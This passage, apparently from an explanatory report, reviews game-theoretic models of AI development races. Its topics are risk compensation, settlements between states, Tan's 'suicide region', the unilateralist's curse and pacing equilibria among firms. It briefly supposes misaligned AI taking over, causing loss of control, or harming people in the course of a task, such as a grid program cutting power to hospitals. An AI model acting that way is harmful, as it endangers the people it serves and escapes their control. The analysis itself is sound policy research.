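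Even a trustworthy inspector needs access, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring required to verify limits on AI. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which an inspector in a large data centre would not detect. Binding commitments are also risky, because a state could use them to make threats as well as promises.

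Timing is also a problem, because rivals need help with an agreement before one of them builds AI that decides the contest, and the AI most capable of helping may arrive at about the same time. Weaker systems could still help with drafting, translation and sorting through inspection data if people checked their work, but this would not solve the problem of trust.

### Spending the gain on speed

The main objection to this argument is that developers may use safer methods to go faster, just as drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Economists call this risk compensation, and competition can strengthen it.

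In 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of how AI developers trade safety against performance, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Each developer chooses a point on a curve between the two. If it accepts more risk, it can expect a more capable system and a larger reward, if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve so that a system with the same performance is safer. But each developer can then move along the new curve towards higher performance, and it has a reason to do so because its rivals can too.

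Total risk falls if developers use only part of the gain from a safety breakthrough to improve performance, and stays the same if they use all of it. Risk can also rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions. The breakthrough must make systems safer at every level of performance, and performance must determine who wins in a specific way.

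Safety improvements do reduce risk when developers have already reached a performance boundary, beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. These developers cannot use the safety gain to increase performance. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when developers are reckless, because reckless developers are already at the boundary. Cautious developers can still increase performance, and a small safety improvement may lead them to do so.

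Competition is not necessary for this to happen. *Notes on risk compensation* works through the case of a single laboratory. Let *C* be the capability of its AI and *S* the amount of safety work that others have done. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), and the laboratory values survival at *C* + *k*, it will choose *C* to maximise

(*C* + *k*)*e*^(−*C*/*S*).

The constant *k* measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no deployment at all if *S* is below *k*. If *k* is 1, the chance of survival changes with safety work as follows:

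| Safety work (*S*) | Survival with no limit on capability | Survival if capability cannot exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 41% | 82% |
| 40 | 38% | 95% |

At first, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because without it, the laboratory would not have deployed anything. The post compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Once flying was safe enough to be common, further improvements made each flight much less likely to crash, because there was little to gain from flying more recklessly.

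### Why wasted safety gains can favour a deal

Developers in a race may respond to alignment progress by taking more risks, which can reduce or erase the safety gain. This risk compensation strengthens the case that alignment research makes settlement more attractive, as long as the settlement stops its members from taking those extra risks too.

In the earlier case, the race risk was 40%, the settlement risk was 35%, and the range was about 8%. A breakthrough would halve both risks if nobody changed their behaviour. If racers keep the whole safety gain, the race risk falls to 20%, the settlement risk falls to 17.5%, and the range shrinks to 3%. If they instead use the whole gain to go faster, the race risk stays at 40% while the settlement risk still falls to 17.5%, and the range grows to 27%.

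The two sides have more to gain from an agreement in the second case because they waste the breakthrough without one. If talks fail, their chance of avoiding catastrophe is also 60% instead of 80%. Some of the extra speed might be worth having for its own sake, which would make racing more attractive and reduce the range. But much of the speed in a race only keeps a developer level with its rivals, so neither side gains from it.

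*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

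When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Firms in that position would benefit from rules that bind all of them, which may be why some AI companies have asked for regulation while investing billions in development.

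Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A safety method that takes fewer resources may have a similar effect, since it leaves each firm with more to spare. If so, such a method would be more likely to reduce danger in an industry with two or three developers than in one with twenty.

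Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit by committing to a slower and safer approach. If the commitment is credible, its competitors slow down too. When safety is easier to achieve, a firm should give up less by making such a commitment, which could lead to mutual restraint without a formal treaty. But the commitment doesn't help if the firm can quietly abandon it, so competitors still need some way to check that the firm is keeping it.

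### When the gain lasts

Evidence from other fields suggests that people usually offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* says that most efforts to make systems safer seem to have at least some of the intended effect, although studies of stock-car racing, where a little more speed can win, have found strong compensation. Developers also need time to respond to alignment progress by building and releasing more capable systems. Until they do, the world is safer than it was, and negotiators might use that time to agree on limits.

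A safety method that protects only moderately capable systems gives developers little reason to build stronger ones, whereas a method that works better as capability increases encourages them to do so. The post therefore recommends, other things equal, making it safer to deploy systems that developers would have deployed anyway.

One commenter objected that developers had little safety-motivated restraint to abandon. The author agreed that this was largely true at the time but thought it might change as AI became more dangerous. The commenter also argued that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are. Such agreement could prevent a disaster even among cautious developers, because the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to press ahead.

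Stafford and colleagues find that a smaller safety improvement is enough to reduce total risk when rivals are very hostile than when they are moderately hostile. Very hostile rivals are already willing to deploy dangerous versions of a technology, so an improvement is less likely to tempt them into something riskier. Moderately hostile rivals may have been avoiding the most dangerous versions, and an improvement could tempt them to deploy those, so it has to be larger to reduce total risk.

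An alignment gain that lasts in a race can also weaken the incentive to settle, because it makes refusing a deal less harmful. Between bitter enemies, alignment research may therefore offer the most protection but the least reason to negotiate.

A limit on capability avoids this conflict if the settlement itself imposes it. Under a cap on computing power like the one Finke proposes, members would have less opportunity to turn safer methods into more capable systems, while racers outside the agreement could still do so. But if members raised the cap whenever safety improved, without first checking how much of the improvement would remain under the higher cap, they would trade the gain for capability as racers do, though more slowly.

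## The case that danger was never enough to stop a race

The third view, that rivals would race despite any danger, is usually raised against proposals to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The think tank argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone.

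### Joining a race that will happen anyway

Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth 0.2 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Its rival will race whatever the state does. If the state stays out, there is a 30% risk that the rival's AI causes a catastrophe, and otherwise the state loses. Staying out is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the state joins, competition raises the risk to 35%, but the state has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its average payoff in that case is 0.6, so joining is worth 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39.

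Now suppose the risks are 90% and 92%. Both choices are dreadful, but joining is still worth more than twice as much as staying out:

| | Less dangerous race | More dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the state stays out | 30% | 90% |
| Risk if it joins | 35% | 92% |
| Value of staying out | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Value of joining | 0.39 | 0.048 |
| Value if both hold back, with a 5% risk | 0.57 | 0.57 |

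Staying out gives the state little protection, because its rival's AI can ruin it anyway. With these payoffs, staying out is better only if joining would cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than two thirds. In the less dangerous race, joining would have to raise the risk of catastrophe from 30% to above 77%. A state deciding alone should therefore care less about how dangerous the race is than about how much danger its joining would add.

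The result also depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. The state would stay out of the less dangerous race if a catastrophe were more than five times as bad as victory is good. It would stay out of the more dangerous race if a catastrophe were more than 1.4 times as bad, because the chance of winning is worth so little there.

For evenly matched states in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the equivalent multiple rises with the danger, from nearly 9 at a 15% risk to about 39 at a 40% risk. This is because taking more risk makes the racer faster, which leaves a state that pauses with almost no chance of winning. Without that extra speed, the multiple would fall below 2. So greater danger encourages a state to stop alone if the danger comes from the technology itself, but may discourage this if it comes from a rival taking risks to go faster.

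Supporters of the first view can reply that this argument covers only states that choose without coordinating. They claimed that fear would make both states more willing to sign a deal, not that it would make one stop while its rival carried on. This reply succeeds against the joining example. If both states hold back, each has an even chance of coming out ahead and the risk is 5%, so restraint is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 to each. That is 0.18 more than a joint race is worth when racing is less dangerous, and 0.52 more when it is more dangerous. The added danger nearly triples what each state gains from an enforceable deal, even though neither would stop alone in either case.

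Danger may also make the deal easier to enforce. Suppose a state that broke the deal would be sure to win and would run the same risk as a lone racer. Cheating would be worth 0.70 in the less dangerous race, more than the 0.57 from keeping the deal, but only 0.10 in the more dangerous one. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) likewise finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of getting it first.

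### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he revised in May 2026, makes a stronger claim. He argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. His model is a preemption game, in which each player chooses when to move and gains by moving first. The players are two states, and the value of AGI, *V*, changes unpredictably over time. The first state to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* its AGI is aligned and it collects *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a ruin that costs each of them *D*. In the strictest version, the second state gets nothing even if all goes well. The two payoffs are

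first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

A state faces the same expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, whether it is first or second, so being first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*. But *V* must be above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π* for deploying to leave the state better off than if AGI did not exist. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each state rushes to deploy an AGI that it expects to make it worse off.

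Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of being aligned, deploying it costs 6, and each state loses 30 if it is misaligned. The states will rush to deploy once AGI is worth 10, although the first to deploy expects a net loss unless AGI is worth at least 30. At a value of 20, for example, the first state expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 12. If each state would instead lose 90 from misalignment, those expected losses rise to 30 and 36, so being first is still better by 6. The states still rush to deploy at a value of 10, but the first now expects a net loss unless AGI is worth at least 70. The greater danger makes them no less willing to race, and it widens the range of values at which they race at an expected loss from 10–30 to 10–70.

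Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy is also deterred. Waiting is then worth about 0, so the loss from ruin no longer cancels out. With the numbers above, a first strike would be attractive only at a value of 30, or 70 if that loss were 90. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plainer version of the same argument, concludes that the threat of mutual destruction will not hold back Washington or Beijing.

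Greater fear of catastrophe can even speed up deployment if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state gives its own AGI a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50%. If the loss from ruin is 30, the state will now deploy once AGI is worth 5 instead of 10. If the loss is 90, it will deploy immediately, even if AGI is worth nothing, to stop its rival from deploying first. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

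For the same reasons, Tan expects "warning shots", disasters that fall short of ending civilisation, to fail to stop a race. His examples are a trading system that crashes the world's markets and a program that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the grid. Such a disaster might convince both states that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but that added harm cancels out in their decision whether to race. If each state trusted its own AI more than its rival's, the disaster would make them hurry. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to bring in new rules that change what the winner gains or risks.

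This prediction is weaker than it looks, because a warning shot would probably also change beliefs about how *likely* ruin is, and that change does not cancel out. If a disaster cut the perceived chance of alignment from 60% to 30%, the states would wait until AGI was worth 20 instead of 10, because they would be less likely to gain that value. (A later section is about how governments have responded to real accidents.) Alignment progress has the opposite effect. If it raised the chance to 90% and ruin meant a loss of 30, the states would deploy once AGI was worth about 7, though they would break even only at 10. So even in Tan's model, safer AI slightly weakens restraint, but it also removes most of the range of values at which deployment is self-defeating.

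The cancellation assumes that ruin is equally bad for both states and equally likely whichever one deploys. Its most important assumption is that if one state does not deploy, the other will. Tan says he treats the rival's acceleration as the default, and he contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, which covers the choice before a race begins. But both states could also hold off. When AGI is worth 20 and ruin is a loss of 30, holding off is worth 0 to each, while the first to deploy expects to lose 6. A state that was confident its rival would wait would therefore wait too.

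The reply about uncoordinated choice thus succeeds against most of Tan's argument, and he accepts part of it. He writes that a state would stop rushing and weigh the risks properly if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. But he expects monitoring to become dangerous near the end of the race, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may release an unsafe system first.

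To prevent that last sprint, Tan proposes that the states share the value of AGI. In the example where ruin means a loss of 30, guaranteeing the second state 40% of the value would delay deployment until AGI was worth 50, which is also when deployment first benefits the two states combined. An agreement to divide the proceeds can therefore also reduce the danger, if the states are rushing mainly because they fear getting nothing. Tan also suggests requiring developers to post a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. To have the same effect as the 40% share, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from ruin, which Tan admits nobody could pay if the ruin were global.

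Tan places today's race inside the suicide region but does not estimate how much AGI is worth, how bad ruin would be or how likely alignment is. He notes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of catastrophe, as his model would predict. But the two countries might also have accelerated if their leaders did not believe the experts.

### When the least worried party decides

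Disagreement about the danger could explain why a rival would race anyway. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm. If they act independently, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

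One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the design secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publishing it would.

Suppose any member of a group can take a step that would do harm of size 1, and each member's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single member would wrongly take the step about 16% of the time. With four members, at least one would take it about half the time, and with ten, about 82% of the time. This can happen even if nobody in the group is selfish or biased towards optimism.

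Unlike this group, AI developers have a selfish interest in going ahead, which makes matters worse. They also read much of the same research, so their errors are probably not independent, and one of them is less likely to be wildly more optimistic than the rest. But the least worried developer does more damage in a race than in the original model. Once that developer starts, the others face the choice in the joining example, and even those who think the risk is 90% may join. Alignment progress that reassured the cautious developers would then change little, because they would already be racing.

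Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence and reasoning first, but warn that disagreement often survives a full discussion. They also advise each member not to act just because its own estimate is favourable. If the step is as likely to be good as bad, and good or bad by about as much as the typical error in an estimate, a member of a group of four should act only when its own estimate is larger than that error. They call the general rule a principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to this principle and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it.

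A binding agreement could hold back the least worried developer, but only if that developer signs it. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block something good. If a treaty would bring each of four countries a benefit of 1, and each misjudges that benefit by the same typical error as before, at least one will refuse to ratify it about half the time.

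The reply about coordination therefore only partly succeeds. The model leaves out that negotiators can offer a reluctant country a larger share of the benefits, or write a treaty that takes effect without it. But a larger share may not satisfy a government that sees no danger and expects to win, and leaving a country out works only if it is too far behind to matter.

### When fear leads to an attack

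If no deal is available, a frightened state can also try to stop its rival by force. In the joining example, suppose an attack on the rival's data centres has an even chance of ending the race with the two sides level, which is worth 0.57, the same as joint restraint, or starting a war that leaves the attacker with nothing. The attack is then worth about 0.29, which is less than joining the less dangerous race (0.39) but far more than joining the more dangerous one (0.048). In this example, greater danger makes the state prefer attacking its rival to joining the race.

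Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war for fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they see reasons to doubt that a state would do so over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy an AI programme, and the two countries leading in AI both have nuclear weapons. The risk would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In that case, Rendall and colleagues think a government might gamble on nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, since the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

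*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which AI develops slowly because each country threatens to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. If the threat alone were enough, fear would restrain both sides without an agreement, which the third view says it cannot do. But AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt. That may be possible while advanced training requires many thousands of chips, but it would be harder if training needed fewer. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns that small acts of sabotage could escalate, because the attacks would stop only when the countries had lost the means to race or to attack each other.

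The reply about uncoordinated choice is weakest against this danger. A working agreement would remove most of the reason to attack, but the fear that makes an agreement valuable also makes an attack more tempting while talks continue. Inspections could make it more tempting still if they showed a government that its rival was close to success.

Alignment progress could therefore help to prevent a war even if it did nothing to stop the race. When it lowers the risks from 90% and 92% to 30% and 35%, an evenly matched state in the example would rather race than attack. But a state that expected to lose, with only a one-in-ten chance of winning, would still do better to attack, because joining the safer race would be worth only about 0.18 to it.

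## Whether lower risk or faster safety work decides between racing and restraint

In most of the examples so far, each side chose once, and alignment progress only lowered the chance of catastrophe. Real rivals can watch each other and change speed as they go, and research can also speed up safety work. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both possibilities. In its model, lower danger can push firms from restraint into racing, while faster safety work favours restraint.

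### Two firms and a safety threshold

Two firms develop AI, and each can set its speed at any moment anywhere from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. The safety threshold marks the most capable AI that anyone can run without risk. It rises at a steady rate *g* between zero and one, so safety work always moves more slowly than a firm at full speed.

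No disaster can happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard may jump as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, and it may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because an AI that is too capable stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

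A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*. If the firm's capability is *A* and its rival's is *B*, the firm's profit at any moment is *e*^(*αA* − *βB*). Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*, and development itself costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two patterns, racing and pacing. When firms race, both go at full speed whatever happens. When they pace, firms that are level with each other and on the threshold advance at rate *g*, which keeps them on it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader waits, though the leader sometimes races a little further first. Level firms that are slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they keep racing because such a long wait would not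 be worthwhile.

### Where the boundaries lie

Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting on the threshold worth the same to the firms as the actual race. If the actual hazard above the threshold is constant, the effective hazard equals it.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not pacing |
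| Between the two boundaries | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower boundary comes from comparing a world where both firms pace with one where both race. Pacing means going slower by 1 − *g*. For each unit of speed both firms give up, a firm loses *α* in profit growth from its own slowdown and gains *β* from its rival's. Its net loss is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but it avoids the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the loss, a firm would rather race. It can start the race alone, because racing from a level start earns it at least as much as a joint race would, whatever its rival does.

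The upper boundary concerns a leader whose rival will race regardless. If this leader slows down to stay on the threshold, it loses (1 − *g*)*α* and gets nothing from the rival in return. It will still slow down if the hazard exceeds that loss, because only the leader's AI is capable enough to be dangerous, and slowing keeps everyone safe until the rival catches up. Racing in every situation is then not an equilibrium, although the theorem does not show that every other equilibrium is safe.

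Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead has just reached the threshold, and racing on is worth 0.345 to it. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if the rival stops racing once it has caught up, but only 0.340 if the rival races on, so the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to stop.

### A cut in the hazard that ends restraint

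If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 5, and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Speed of safety work (*g*) | Boundaries | Equilibrium | Chance of disaster within two time units if the firms race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing only | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 55% |

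If alignment progress cuts the hazard from 0.7 to 0.4, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that had been pacing along the threshold, where they faced no risk, would start to race and face a 55% chance of disaster within two time units. If safety work then sped up from 0.5 to 0.7, pacing would be an equilibrium again, but so would racing.

These firms are very impatient. If they discount future profits at 50% a year, then one time unit is ten years, the hazards are 7% and 4% a year, and the 55% chance of disaster builds up over twenty years.

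The cut in the hazard does harm only if the firms would otherwise have paced. If they would have raced anyway, it lowers their chance of disaster over those two time units from 75% to 55%. It raises the average chance of disaster only if the firms had been more than about 27% likely to pace. That threshold is much lower than the 86% chance of a deal in the earlier example of a bargain between two powers, partly because pacing is perfectly safe here and partly because a race is still very dangerous after the progress.

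A binding agreement would not solve the problem at a hazard of 0.4. For firms that are level and on the threshold, racing is worth 0.227 and pacing 0.222, so neither would sign. Each firm considers only the future profits it would lose in a disaster, not the losses to everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of those other losses into account. A government could make them do so through liability, or it could impose a speed limit. At a hazard of 0.7, by contrast, both firms prefer pacing, and an agreement could give each the confidence to start.

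With these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh can also show that, at the lower hazard, two firms that start level on the threshold will race forever. This holds even if the firms can base their behaviour on everything that has happened so far, which lets them reward restraint and punish cheating.

### Three kinds of alignment progress

Alignment progress could enter this model in three ways. It could lower the hazard at a given distance above the threshold, for instance through better ways to contain a misbehaving system. It could speed up safety work, for instance if researchers learned to check a new AI system in weeks instead of months. Or a single discovery could raise the threshold all at once. This mapping is an interpretation. In the model, the threshold never jumps, and it rises at a rate that neither firm can change by spending more on safety.

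Lower hazard and faster safety work have opposite effects on restraint because pacing depends on the ratio of the hazard to the speed that pacing gives up, 1 − *g*. In the example, pacing is possible only if this ratio is at least 1. The ratio starts at 1.4, falls to 0.8 when the hazard drops, then rises to 1.33 when safety work speeds up. Many discoveries would probably both lower the hazard and speed up safety work. A discovery that cut the hazard from 0.7 to 0.4 would have to raise *g* from 0.5 to at least 0.6 to keep pacing possible, and to about 0.71 to keep the ratio at 1.4.

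Faster safety work has a smaller effect if the hazard grows with the gap. Firms give up less speed by pacing, but racing also becomes less dangerous because racing firms stay closer to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that, on balance, faster safety work never makes pacing harder to sustain. This result might not hold if danger accelerated as the gap widened, because their proof assumes that each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the last.

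Even under their assumption, safety work that almost keeps up with full-speed development does not guarantee restraint. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises linearly above it, with the same profits and discount rate as before. Pacing is then possible only if the hazard rises by more than 4 for each unit of capability above the threshold, however close *g* comes to 1. Racing also remains an equilibrium at slopes up to 8.

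AI may also do much of the safety research, but it would then probably speed up capability research too. If it doubled the top speed of both, the gap between them would double, and with a constant hazard the boundaries would rise from 0.5 and 1 to 1 and 2. Pacing would no longer be possible at a hazard of 0.7. Restraint therefore depends on how fast safety work is compared with the fastest possible development, and speeding up both can make restraint harder.

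A single jump in the threshold changes where the firms stand but not the boundaries. At a hazard of 0.7, level firms that have gone above the threshold will pause together only if safety can catch up within about 0.04 time units, or roughly five months if a time unit is ten years. A discovery could bring firms that were too far above the threshold back within that range and start a lasting pause. At a hazard of 0.4, it would only give them a safe period. A jump worth one year of full-speed development would let firms on the threshold race safely for two years before crossing it again, because safety work continues at half their speed.

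### When each side chooses once

Roussel and colleagues sort the results of their model into four "strategic worlds", three of which resemble the regions in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Below the earlier threshold of 1.6, evenly matched states are in Preemption, where both race. Above the threshold of nearly 9, they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause. Between the two thresholds, they are in Trust, where they may do either.

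The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both took the same precautions. It will pause even against a racing laggard if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.4 times as bad as victory would be good. But the laggard will race against a pausing leader unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 3.6 times as bad, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If both think a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

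Roussel and colleagues put the risk from racing at 15%, although median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often nearer 5%. They wanted to include disasters that people would survive, such as a permanent loss of control, and survey estimates for those are higher. They acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain. A state that considered only extinction, and so put the risk at 5%, would keep to a joint pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 2.9 times as bad as victory would be good.

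A simpler game is much more sensitive to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose nobody gets advanced AI if both sides hold back, while a side that builds alone is sure to win unless its AI is misaligned. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a side gains from building alone only when the risk is below 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the risk must be below 1%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below these thresholds and a trust dilemma above them.

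Alignment progress could therefore change what a settlement must include. In a trust dilemma, inspections may be enough, because each side wants to comply as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, the settlement also needs penalties, because each side would cheat even if it were certain the other was complying.

The two models disagree about how quickly this happens. The table shows how many times worse a catastrophe has to be than victory is good before an evenly matched state keeps to a joint pause:

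| Risk from racing | Roussel and colleagues | Simpler game |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 19 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 99 |

In the simpler game, a side that cheats wins the race however safe its AI is, so alignment progress keeps making cheating more attractive. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing almost safely is hardly any faster than pausing, so the multiple never rises above 4. This assumption fits a race in which the winner cuts corners on testing, but it fits less well if alignment researchers find a method that doesn't slow development, since a cheater could then be both fast and safe.

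The size of the winner's advantage also matters. The thresholds of 1.6 and nearly 9 assume that the loser gets nothing. If the loser could count on 30% of what a safe victory is worth, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9. That would help sustain a joint pause about as much as raising the risk of racing from 15% to 25%. Promises to share the benefits could therefore replace some of the restraint lost as AI becomes safer, if the loser can rely on them.

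Lower decisiveness has a similar effect. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues represent it through uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. If that uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to succeed.

### Laggards that deploy early

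In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind can race without endangering anyone, because only the most capable AI creates a hazard. Stafford and colleagues assume instead that a laggard can cause a disaster with a weaker technology that it does not yet understand. In one of their examples, a laggard that deploys the best version it can build runs an 11% risk of disaster. If it waited until it knew as much as the leader, it could deploy an equally capable version at a 1% risk.

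A very hostile laggard deploys early if its weaker technology is likely enough to win, even though the model assumes that a disaster is always worse than defeat. The leader may then also deploy early to win before the laggard causes a disaster. A leader that pauses to let safety work catch up could therefore be making a mistake if its rival is hostile and not far behind.

Their model also has a similar jump from restraint to recklessness. In an example with fairly mild hostility, one state is ahead, and both states' choices depend on the risk of deploying the most powerful version a state can build. If that risk is above about 20%, both hold back while one is ahead, and deploy only the safer version if they draw level. If it is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions straight away. With the example's other values, cutting the risk from 21% to 16% raises the total chance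 of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Even at 5%, the lowest risk the example allows, the total is still slightly higher than at 21%.

These totals come from the safest equilibrium in each case, so they show how well the states could do if they coordinated. Stafford and colleagues find that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

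### What a deal is worth when the danger is lower

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much an agreement on speed could achieve at two levels of danger. It models the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they spend half, the period lasts 18 months.

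Gan takes the higher level of danger, a 75% chance of catastrophe in a race, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The lower level, 25%, is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Both figures are illustrative, and the comparison matters more than the levels. Under a common rule, the laboratories all adopt the single research share that maximises their total payoff.

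| | More dangerous race | Less dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in a race | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Reduction | 69 points | 21 points |

The common rule is worth less than a third as much in the less dangerous race, which supports the argument that safer AI weakens the motive to settle. But even there, the rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, which is still a very large gain. The laboratories would also still want to slow down sharply if they could do it together. Under the common rule, they would spend less than 1% of their computing power on capability research in either race.

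The laboratories race anyway because each has different incentives when it decides alone. In the more dangerous race, a laboratory deciding alone would accept another month of delay only if it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.083 (a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe). Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize for arriving early, and the rest from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

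When the danger is lower, the hazard reduction that a single laboratory requires falls from 0.083 to 0.017. The share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule that is explained by the prize also falls, from 65% to 44% when averaged over the two ways of calculating it, and disregard for the danger to others then explains more than the prize does. This suggests that sharing the prize would do most to slow a very dangerous race, and that making laboratories pay for the risks they create would become relatively more important as AI became safer.

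The table cannot show whether lower danger makes laboratories race harder, because Gan adjusts the decisiveness of the contest so that they spend half their computing power on research in both cases. In another calculation, the contest stays the same and safety research becomes 25% more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories didn't react. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For improvements of 25% or more, this reaction cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

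If safety research became twice as productive, the chance of catastrophe would be 44% in a race and 3.5% under a common rule. An agreement would then reduce that chance by about 40 percentage points instead of 69. If the contest were half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall to 49% even without any progress in safety.

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. Gan finds that all three would slow to that pace without a rule if each published every capability finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. But laboratories might publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

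### Why the models disagree

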